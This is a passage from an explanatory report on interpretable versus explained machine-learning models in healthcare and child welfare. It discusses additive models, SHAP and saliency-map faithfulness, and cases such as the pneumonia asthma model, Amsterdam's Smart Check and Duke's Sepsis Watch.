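The weakness of an additive model is that one factor's effect can't depend on another. In the invented child protection model, the risk is 10% for a child aged one or over with fewer than three earlier referrals. It rises to 30% with three or more referrals, but stays at 10% if the child is instead under one. An additive model that fits those three cases must predict 30% for a baby with three or more referrals, because being under one adds nothing to the risk when there are fewer referrals. The true figure is 50%. To match it, the additive model needs an extra term that multiplies the odds by 7/3 only when both factors are present. Explainable boosting machines can include such pair terms, and a designer can draw each one as a coloured grid with one factor along each side. But a model with 55 factors has 1,485 possible pairs, so the software keeps only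 a few, and there is no simple way to draw a combination of three factors.

The standard example of how the curves can help involves pneumonia. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, made of readable rules, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would have taken away that treatment. The researchers feared that the neural network had picked up the same pattern, and perhaps others nobody could see, so they decided against using it on patients.

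In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem using an additive model with pair terms. Asthma is a yes-or-no factor, so its graph has only two heights, and it plainly showed the lower risk. An engineer could remove the asthma term without changing the rest of the model.

A SHAP bar labelled "asthma: lowers risk" might have revealed the same problem, but only when a patient with asthma came along, and changing the bar would not have corrected the model. The curves are the model itself, so they cover every patient at once and can be edited to correct it. These advantages mostly help the people who build and approve the model, who have days to study the graphs and can ask a lung specialist about any that look odd. A doctor on a night shift benefits because those people have already checked the graphs.

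### Whether simple models are less accurate

If simple models made many more mistakes, using them for the sake of a clear display would harm patients and families. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth" for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, yet an additive model performed just as well and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models to find errors in the data, then fixing them, produced larger gains.

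Rudin also offers a reason to expect this. Many models usually fit a finite set of records almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. Rudin presents this as a theory, and it doesn't guarantee that such a simple model exists for any particular dataset.

Older results mostly support Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Several recent papers also find the gap small. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that the explainable boosting machine performs as well as XGBoost, a popular black-box method that adds up many decision trees. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost on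 two datasets and did slightly worse on three. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but less accurate when the outcome depends on combinations of many factors.

The choice among simple models matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes, which include most of those frontline professionals deal with, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reveal in advance which method would do best. An agency that finds one simple model weak therefore hasn't shown that it needs a black box.

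But the best black boxes have improved a great deal since 2018. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public benchmark that ranks methods on 51 real datasets with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A method with a 400-point lead should beat a lower-rated one on about ten datasets out of eleven. On the benchmark's October 2026 leaderboard, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, linear models are near the bottom. LightGBM, a relative of XGBoost, scores 1,411 when carefully tuned. Google's TabFM scores 1,781, so it should beat LightGBM on nearly nine datasets in ten.

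TabFM is a foundation model for tables, a large neural network trained before it receives any of the agency's data. It takes in the agency's past cases together with the new case and produces a prediction directly, so there aren't even task-specific weights to inspect.

These results make the general claim that simple models match complex ones weaker than it was when Rudin wrote. They don't settle what an agency should do, because an Elo rating reflects how often a method wins, so a tiny advantage on every dataset would produce a high rating. TabArena also tests each method on cases drawn at random from the same dataset as its training cases, whereas a hospital's patients and a county's families change over time. Rudin proposed that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. A county could then compare the two on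 its own task and decide whether, say, one more correct prediction in a hundred is worth using a model nobody can read.

The claim fails more clearly for images. A short list of pixels would explain nothing, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. A photograph gets the label "clay-colored sparrow" because its head and throat resemble those of earlier sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a viewer can see which patches it matched but not why it matched them.

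Free text causes a similar problem. A model with one weight per word can be displayed, but it would treat "the father hit the child" and "the child hit the father" as the same report. If people instead turn the text into named factors, such as "caller saw an injury", the model can be simple, but it will miss any factor that nobody thought to name.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried an interpretable model, Smart Check, on real welfare applications (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025). Caseworkers check each application for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. The city built Smart Check because it wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to be justified. The model was an explainable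 boosting machine that used 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age.

The software gave staff a label for each application, "worth investigating" if the risk score was above 0.56 and not worth investigating otherwise. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the tool also made clear which data had led to the label, but the entry does not describe the screen. One enforcement officer checked whether the label was justified, a second investigated, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

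In early tests, Smart Check wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city changed how much weight the training gave to past cases from each group, and the gap nearly disappeared. The live pilot in 2023 covered almost 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the old process and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved it. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model. The responsible city official ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found such bias very difficult to justify.

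Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application in the pilot alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison between the model and the caseworkers is much rougher.

The curves didn't show the model's faults, though they were open to inspection throughout and the city even gave the model to journalists. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of applicants, so Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. The labels also depended on investigators' subjective judgements. Gender wasn't in the model, so there was no gender curve in which anyone could have seen the problem affecting women. The city found these problems by counting who was wrongly flagged, which it could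 also have done with a black box.

### What people do with a model they can see

A model can be simple in form and still too long to read, like the one in Colorado, so it isn't enough for a model to be linear. Rudin would probably agree, since the case for short models is based on research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

Even eight weights may be too many. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two factors or eight. Only some participants saw the weights, but all saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

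People who saw the two-factor model with its weights were best at guessing what the model would predict, while those who saw all eight weights were worst, behind even people who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants with the clear two-factor model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the eight-factor black box, even though they would have done better if they had simply adopted the model's price. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to normal American levels, gave the same result.

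The participants were not professionals, and nobody was harmed if they got a price wrong. A nurse would probably notice an impossible combination of vital signs sooner than a member of the public would notice that a home has too many bathrooms. Still, the finding contradicts the main practical hope for transparent models, that people who can see the calculation will catch its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the model's weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also got a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The note gave them a reason to doubt the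 prediction, and it would have worked just as well with a black-box model.

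## The case against explaining the model's logic to the person who uses it

Critics of explanation want more help like the note about unusual apartments, which warned people about a particular case without explaining how the model worked. Some would rely on testing the model, and others would help professionals check its answer against the patient or family they are seeing.

### Trusting a model the way doctors trust aspirin

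Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods, but they knew from experience that both drugs helped. Similarly, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) note in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that a ward doctor knows how often a blood test is wrong but often has little idea how the laboratory gets the result, and relies on regulators to make sure the test is dependable. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), which reviews the arguments on both sides, describes this as putting a system's proven performance ahead of an explanation of how it works.

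A convincing explanation can do harm if people accept it in place of a test. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. This sounded right until a series of clinical trials showed that it was false. A sensible list of factors beside a model's score could reassure a doctor in the same way. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that the prediction is reliable.

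Instead of an explanation, people who hold this view want developers to name the decision the model is for, test the model on data from several places, and compare it with current practice in a trial that measures what happens to patients. The hospital should then keep checking the model and use it only for that decision. Spain's police algorithm would fail this standard, since the BBC found that nobody had independently audited it.

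They also address the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. They say the model was right about who would die under the care hospitals were giving, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different question, whom to send home. This is fair, but testing the model on past records would not have exposed the danger, because the patients with asthma had survived. A trial that sent them home would have exposed it by harming them. The researchers avoided this because they could read the rules of one model, so someone did need to see the logic, but it didn't have to be the doctor on duty.

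### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina uses a model called Sepsis Watch that gives no reasons for its scores. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can make organs fail. About one in five patients admitted to the hospital develop it, and about one in ten of those die during their stay. An earlier alert system had exhausted the staff. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

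The new model is a neural network that estimates every hour how likely a patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Sendak and colleagues, who developed it, had two main reasons for not explaining the scores. First, experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis, so it wasn't clear what a good explanation would look like. Second, hospitals are supposed to treat sepsis in a standard way whatever caused it, so the reason for a high score would rarely change what the doctor did next. The second reason doesn't apply to child protection, where the reason for concern affects whom a worker calls and what she asks.

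Specially trained nurses handle the scores. A nurse monitors all the emergency patients on a tablet, which shows a coloured card for each. The card is black if the patient already meets the criteria, and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk. For every black or red card, the nurse phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. If the doctor agrees that the patient has sepsis, the nurse tracks the treatment until every step is complete.

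The nurses added a step that the designers hadn't planned. They read the patient's record before phoning, so that they could tell the doctor what the patient had come in with and which tests had already been ordered. The doctors did get reasons, but these came from a nurse and were about the patient, not the model. Sendak and colleagues concluded that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output doesn't, and that turning an output into a decision takes a lot of work.

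The team tested the model on emergency visits from March to August 2018 that weren't in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.943, which is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. But a card turns red when the score passes 60%, and at that threshold only 20% of the alerts were correct. This can happen despite the high AUROC because patients without sepsis are so much more common that even a low rate of false alarms among them produces more false alerts than true ones. A nurse who read a score of 60% as a 60% chance of sepsis would overestimate the risk threefold, and a bar chart of factors wouldn't show her the error.

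A one-page sheet called "Model Facts", based on a medicine label, gives staff a sepsis model's test results and limits. It says the model predicts sepsis within four hours, that nobody has tested it in intensive care, and that its accuracy for a second episode during a long stay still needs checking. It also warns that high scores come without a rationale, and tells hospitals to stop using the model if staff raise concerns or its performance gets worse.

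Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. The nurses had received thorough in-person training and data on the programme's success, and they thought the model was accurate. The doctors had heard about it in meetings and emails and trusted it less. One doctor had sent two patients to intensive care without getting a call about either. Several doctors wanted to hear about cases they had missed and the model had caught, which would show them its track record rather than explain its logic.

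Another doctor's complaint is harder to answer for those who favor testing the model over explaining it. This doctor was convinced that the model gave great weight to blood cultures, because a call seemed to come an hour after every order for one. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so if the complaint was right, some of the model's correct alerts gave them no new information. A high AUROC wouldn't reveal that problem but a list of factors would have, although the developers could also have found it by counting how many alerts came after an order for a blood culture.

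Sepsis Watch is good evidence that a hospital can get staff to use a model that nobody explains to them, but weaker evidence that this helps patients. The people who built the system wrote the main account of it while the trial of its effects was still running.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A model could be right about 930 of 1,000 patients but only ten of the fifty who have a rare condition. A fact sheet could truthfully report an accuracy of 93% and still mislead a doctor treating one of those fifty. The sheet can include a warning only if somebody has thought to measure the model's accuracy for that group separately.

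Fok and Weld point out in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that a doctor who always follows whichever has the better overall record, herself or the model, can do no better than that one alone. To beat both, she needs some way to recognise when the one with the better record is wrong.

Accuracy also varies between places and over time. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's output depends on how local staff take measurements and fill in records. For this reason, Duke trained its model on its own patients, and the developers tracked what it was doing on a monitor in their office. A small county would struggle to do the same, and it would have to wait two years to learn whether a prediction about a child's removal was right. A model can also pass every test and then receive bad data, as happened in Allegheny County when a database fault turned real counts into zeros.

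Defenders of explanation also argue that accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on it. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understood and used could do more good than a better one they ignored. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can give users a working understanding of a black box, make doctors more accurate when they use it, and help them justify their decisions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) also replies to the critics. Trials can settle whether explanations make doctors more accurate.

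### Answers that are easy to check

Fok and Weld think an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it makes the answer easier to check. In their example, a computer reports that a maze has a way out and draws the route. If the user follows the line and it never crosses a wall, she knows the answer is right without searching the maze herself. The explanation doesn't have to reflect how the computer actually found the route. But a line that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.

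A box drawn around a suspected fracture comes close to this. The doctor looks at the spot and may see the break. If there is no box, she still has to examine the whole X-ray to be sure nothing is broken.

The bars explaining a child protection score help much less with checking the answer than a path drawn through a maze does. They let a screener check that there were four earlier referrals, but she can't check whether the authorities will remove the child within two years, because it hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld accept that most real decisions are like this. An explanation may still expose a mistake, for example when a system bases a diagnosis of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare, because a wrong answer often comes with a believable reason. And even when the reason is absurd, the answer may still be right, so the doctor has to start the diagnosis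 again.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments in which people got an AI system's advice with an explanation. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people with the system did better than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the advice and a confidence score. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, and the five tasks were all mazes, trivia or other question answering. Their standard is also strict, since an explanation could improve a doctor's decisions without making her and the model together better than the model alone.

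### Evidence for and against each option

Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, in which the user wants the nearest one. A line drawn to the recommended exit helps little, because another exit may be closer. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would work.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes something similar for diagnosis. Its example is a computer display for diagnosing skin lesions, which can belong to any of seven categories. The display shows the likely ones in bold (here melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis) but recommends none of them. The doctor picks one to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees the evidence for it (the lesion's place on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding) and against it (the uneven shape, the itching and a recent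 change of colour). She can then examine melanoma in the same way.

Miller thinks a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer, and that explaining it mostly gives them more arguments for that answer. Experts often start with a hunch, but the good ones try to disprove it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who stuck to their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees reached a conclusion quickly and then looked for evidence against it.

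Software can put a number on each piece of evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of a sign = log (how common the sign is if the diagnosis is right ÷ how common it is if the diagnosis is wrong)

With invented figures for two signs of basal cell carcinoma:

| Sign | Lesions of this type | Other lesions | Effect on the odds | Weight |
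|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds | 40% | 10% | Multiplied by 4 | +1.39 |
| Itches | 10% | 20% | Halved | −0.69 |

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. If a lesion bleeds and itches, the sum of the two weights doubles the odds that it is a basal cell carcinoma. Adding weights is valid only if the signs are independent. If bleeding and scarring usually occur together, adding their weights counts much of the same evidence twice. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this method to photographs of skin lesions, using visual concepts instead of single pixels.

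Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 members of the public, who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. The model was wrong about six of the twelve houses, but participants didn't know its error rate. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence. The third saw the evidence for all three price levels but no prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
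|---|---|---|---|
| Went along with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Departed from the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence for every price repeated far fewer of the model's mistakes, and no group was significantly slower than another. They also did slightly better on a score that penalises confident errors. But they rejected more of the model's correct answers, which matters more when the model is more accurate. If a model were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in this experiment, showing evidence for every option would prevent at most 21 errors in 1,000 cases and cause about 59 new ones. It would prevent more errors than it caused only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time. Professionals might behave differently with a model they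 knew to be good, but this experiment can't show whether they would, because its model was wrong half the time.

The evidence can also point to the wrong answer. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up experiment chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

Miller concedes that the approach takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The approach suits serious, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends it under similar conditions. A hospital specialist with a puzzling lesion may have that time, but a Colorado screener, who has five to ten minutes for each report, probably doesn't.

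### Other ways to check a case

The simplest aid is a link to the source records. A screener who sees "four earlier referrals" could click to read them and check whether they all concerned the same incident. The Duke nurses did this by hand when they opened a patient's record before phoning.

A screen can also show similar past cases with known outcomes. This works best when the outcome is a fact about the patient. A photograph of a similar mole can come with a laboratory's diagnosis, whereas the file of a similar family records only what an agency decided to do, which is partly why the Colorado screeners objected to such comparisons. (Researchers have tried similar images with doctors, and the results belong with the other medical trials.)

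A designer can show uncertainty by printing a probability or by listing every diagnosis nearly as likely as the top one. Miller prefers the list because people may fixate on the option with the highest probability.

Past accuracy for cases like this one may be the most useful of these aids, because a model can be right more often when it gives one answer than when it gives another. The X-ray software in the Singapore clinic flags 93.2% of abnormal X-rays and passes 71.7% of normal ones. If one X-ray in ten were abnormal, then out of 1,000 it would flag 93 abnormal ones and 255 normal ones, so only 27% of its flags would be right. It would pass the other 652, of which seven would be abnormal, so 99% of its passes would be right. A doctor who knows this can concentrate on the flagged X-rays.

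Deciding which cases are "like this one" is difficult. A broad group hides exceptions, and a narrow one may contain too few cases to estimate the model's accuracy well. If the model was right in 18 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy for such cases could plausibly be from about 70% to 99%.

Checking individual cases can also miss a fault in the model as a whole. An Amsterdam caseworker looking at one woman's application would have seen some oddities, but not that Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often than men.

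### Systems that professionals can contest

Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020) object in *Shaping Our Tools* that explanations are usually static and leave professionals passively receiving the model's output. A professional who finds a mistake can usually do no more than override the model in that one case. They want systems that let professionals challenge an output when they receive it, and they want developers to use those objections to improve the systems.

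Kluttz and colleagues borrow some of their design principles from a team that built software to assess psychotherapists. Users should be able to trace an overall score back through the steps that produced it, ask questions, and record their disagreement. Kluttz and colleagues add that professionals should set thresholds, such as the score at which a card turns red. At Duke, a system like this would have let the doctor who distrusted the blood cultures file an objection, which the developers could have tested.

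The proposal still requires explanation, because tracing a score back to its sources takes some account of the model's reasoning. The recommended tools even include LIME, the method behind the bars in the HIV clinic's mock-up. The proposal also depends on the professionals being right, since a model that learns from their corrections will pick up their prejudices as well as their expertise.

Kluttz and colleagues want people affected by a decision to be able to contest it too, but that may be hard in practice. *Contestability on the Margins*, which looks at public services in the United States and India, found that contesting a decision was burdensome and that applicants might not succeed without support. Some procedures helped before a decision was made, by requiring officials to ask about a person's circumstances before refusing an application. An agency could require the same before its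 staff act on a high score.

### What each position predicts

If testing is enough, explaining a well-tested model to professionals should make little difference to their decisions, and telling them about its known weaknesses should help more. Trials would count against this view if they showed that explanations helped doctors catch errors not listed in any fact sheet.

If Fok and Weld are right, explanations should help when a professional can check the algorithm's answer by looking, as with a fracture, but do little for forecasts, such as whether a man will attack his partner again. An unfaithful explanation should work as well as a faithful one that is equally easy to check. Evidence that bars reliably improved screeners' forecasts would seriously weaken their argument.

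If Miller's proposal is right, professionals will follow fewer wrong recommendations when they see evidence for every option and have time to read it. Contestability should lower the error rate over months, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't test whether it does.

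## Whether the picture matches what the model did

The bars beside a score can help a screener discount a factor she knows is wrong, or avoid counting a factor twice, only if they accurately show how much each factor contributed to the model's score.

### One child, three answers

The invented model that illustrated SHAP gives a risk of 30% for three or more earlier referrals, 10% for a child under one, 50% for both and 10% for neither. For a baby in a family with four referrals, there are three reasonable ways to work out what each factor contributed:

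| Method | Child under one | Three or more referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the factor to a case with neither | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| SHAP | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Remove the factor from this case | 20 | 40 | 60 |

All three figures are correct. The 0 is what the child's age would add in a family with few referrals. The 20 is how far the risk would fall if this family's child were older, which is probably what a screener takes a bar to mean. SHAP's 10 is the average of the two, so it doesn't match the effect of changing the age in either kind of family.

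The figures also depend on the comparison case. The table compares the baby with a child who has neither factor. Compared with an older child whose family also has many referrals, the baby is 20 points higher, and the whole difference comes from age. Compared with a baby whose family has few referrals, the difference is 40 points, and all of it comes from the referrals. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that even the average SHAP normally uses may not resemble a typical patient. If a hospital replaces last year's comparison patients with this year's, the bars can change even though the model and the patient are the same.

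Real methods disagree in the same way. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six methods on four tasks and reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations put the factors in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated.

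Even the way a factor is recorded can change the bars. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers sorted people's ages into bands and left the model alone. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the set-up, between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class while their SHAP contributions changed a lot. LIME, which estimates its contributions from random variations of a case, was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the researchers repeated the same calculation.

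### Factors that go together

Suppose a county also records whether it has investigated a family before, and it has investigated every family with three or more referrals and no others. A model uses only the number of referrals, and gives a risk of 30% to families with three or more and 10% to the rest. If half of the families are in each group, the average risk is 20%, and families with three or more referrals are 10 points above it.

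One version of SHAP fills in a left-out factor with values from other families, regardless of the factors already included for this one. It gives the referrals all 10 points and the investigation none, which matches what the model did. Another version uses only families that share the factors already included. Once the investigation is included, the referrals can be inferred from it, so the prediction rises to 30% before the referrals are added. This version averages the results of adding the investigation first and adding the referrals first, so each factor gets 5 points, and the screen would show a bar for an investigation the model never used.

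Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the factors are independent, which they rarely are in a family's records. Mixing values freely also creates families that don't exist, such as one with four referrals and no investigation. The simple model here handles these without trouble, but a neural network won't have been trained on such a family and could give it almost any risk.

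The credit given to each factor can also change when an agency retrains its model. A model that adds 20 points for the referrals makes the same predictions for these families as one that adds 10 for the referrals and 10 for the investigation. Training may produce either model, depending on small differences in the data. A screener who sees that the referrals' bar is half as long as last year might conclude that referrals now matter less, even though every family's score is the same as before.

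### What a bar can't show about changes

Professionals often want to know what would happen to the output if a factor changed. The HIV clinician who planned to fix transport first was reading the bars that way. Take two invented hospital models that use only heart rate:

| Heart rate | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (comparison patient) | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 25% | 40% |
| 110 (this patient) | 30% | 30% |
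| 120 | 35% | 20% |

Both models give this patient's heart rate a bar of +20, because the predicted risk is 30% at a heart rate of 110 and 10% at 70. But if the heart rate fell to 100, model A's predicted risk would go down and model B's would go up. Nobody could tell from the bar which model the hospital had bought.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem is general. For any case, any factor and any two different ways the output might respond to small changes in that factor, such as rising or falling, there are two models that respond in those ways but give the factor exactly the same contribution. Any rule for reading the response from the bar will therefore fail for some models, and it can't be guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

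The proof applies only to methods that meet two conditions. The contributions they assign must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each factor, they must treat each factor as if it were alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each factor along a path from a comparison case to the real one, meet both conditions. The proof also requires that the factor can take many values, that some comparison cases lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the model comes from a class flexible enough to bend in different ways, such as neural networks.

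A plain weighted sum, like the Colorado model, is not that flexible. If three referrals get −4 points and the average is five, each referral must add 2 points, so a reader can work out from the bar how a change in the number of referrals would affect the score.

The theorem is about guarantees, so SHAP could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on eight public datasets, including wines, credit applications and photographs, but no patient data. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a factor would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the factor at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images.

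SHAP was only meant to divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, but a busy doctor who sees only bars on a screen has no hint that the obvious way to read them is wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by defining a specific question and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a lower heart rate would reduce the output, software can run the model again with a lower heart rate. This requires many more runs when many factors may change together. For ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. With the same limit, their formula for a single factor requires only about five runs. The what-if view in Colorado reran the model in this way, so its results were faithful to the model.

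### Tests on hospital models

A common test of faithfulness is to remove the factors that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. If it barely changes, those factors can't have mattered much. Removing the lowest-ranked factors should make little difference.

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to neural networks that predict death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes from American hospital records. They trained three networks for each task and compared the explanations with factors highlighted at random. SHAP did better than random highlighting in all nine combinations of network and task, but LIME did worse than random highlighting in three. Integrated Gradients did better than SHAP in seven of the nine. SHAP was also slow, taking an estimated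 300 hours for 137,778 patients. That is about eight seconds per patient, which would be tolerable for viewing one patient on a screen but not for rescoring every patient in a hospital every few minutes.

SHAP can therefore identify factors that matter without showing which way a change in them would move the output. The removal test is also imperfect. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that its results depend on what the tester puts in place of the removed values, and that different versions of the test can disagree. The alternative is to train a model on artificial data in which the right answer is known, and check whether the explanation finds the planted factor. This works only if the model learned to use that factor, and high accuracy doesn't prove that it did.

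### Scrambling the model behind a heat map

Heat maps are especially hard to judge by eye. A map that colours the patch of pneumonia on an X-ray looks right even if the software coloured it for reasons that had nothing to do with the model.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing it had learned was left, and redrew the heat map after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. They also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers. This network has not learned what makes a picture a bird, so its maps should differ from those of a properly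 trained one.

Grad-CAM, which is common in medicine, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did a combination of the two methods. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. With random weights, the numbers behind its maps no longer matched those from the trained model in showing which pixels had raised the output and which had lowered it, but a person could still make out the bird.

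*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the scrambling test depends on the pictures. When researchers used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A failure may therefore be due as much to using a picture with one obvious object as to the method.

Passing also proves little, because it shows only that the map depends on the model somehow, not that the coloured area drove the output. A benchmark for X-rays can go further by having radiologists outline each abnormality and measuring how well the colour overlaps with the outline. But the overlap depends on both the model and the map. Suppose a model has learned to recognise pneumonia from a marker that one hospital puts in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful map would colour the marker and score badly, while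 an unfaithful map that coloured the lung would score well. A tester can tell the two apart by covering the coloured area and checking whether the output falls.

### How clinicians responded to conflicting explanations

In 2024, Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in Australian intensive care. Their study is the best evidence so far on what professionals do when explanations of the same output conflict. Half of the group had more than 20 years' experience. In online interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the participants saw a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient's vital signs will set off the ward's early-warning alarm. They were shown two real cases, each with the top three factors listed by two explanation methods.

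For the first patient, one method gave the top rank to the vital sign that set off the alarm, and the other left it out. For the second patient, both methods listed that vital sign but ranked it differently. The researchers had deliberately chosen two cases in which the model's prediction was correct.

Most of the clinicians took the conflict calmly. Twelve said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it with everything else they knew. Three said different evidence often leads to the same decision. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong. But three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse people, and one senior doctor said information taken out of context might be enough "to make me less certain".

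This is a sensible response to an alarm in intensive care, where the doctor can go and look at the patient, but a Colorado screener has no such check. The conflict was also easy to tolerate in the study because the alerts were right. A doctor trying to spot a false alarm needs to know which list to believe, and the interviews didn't cover that.

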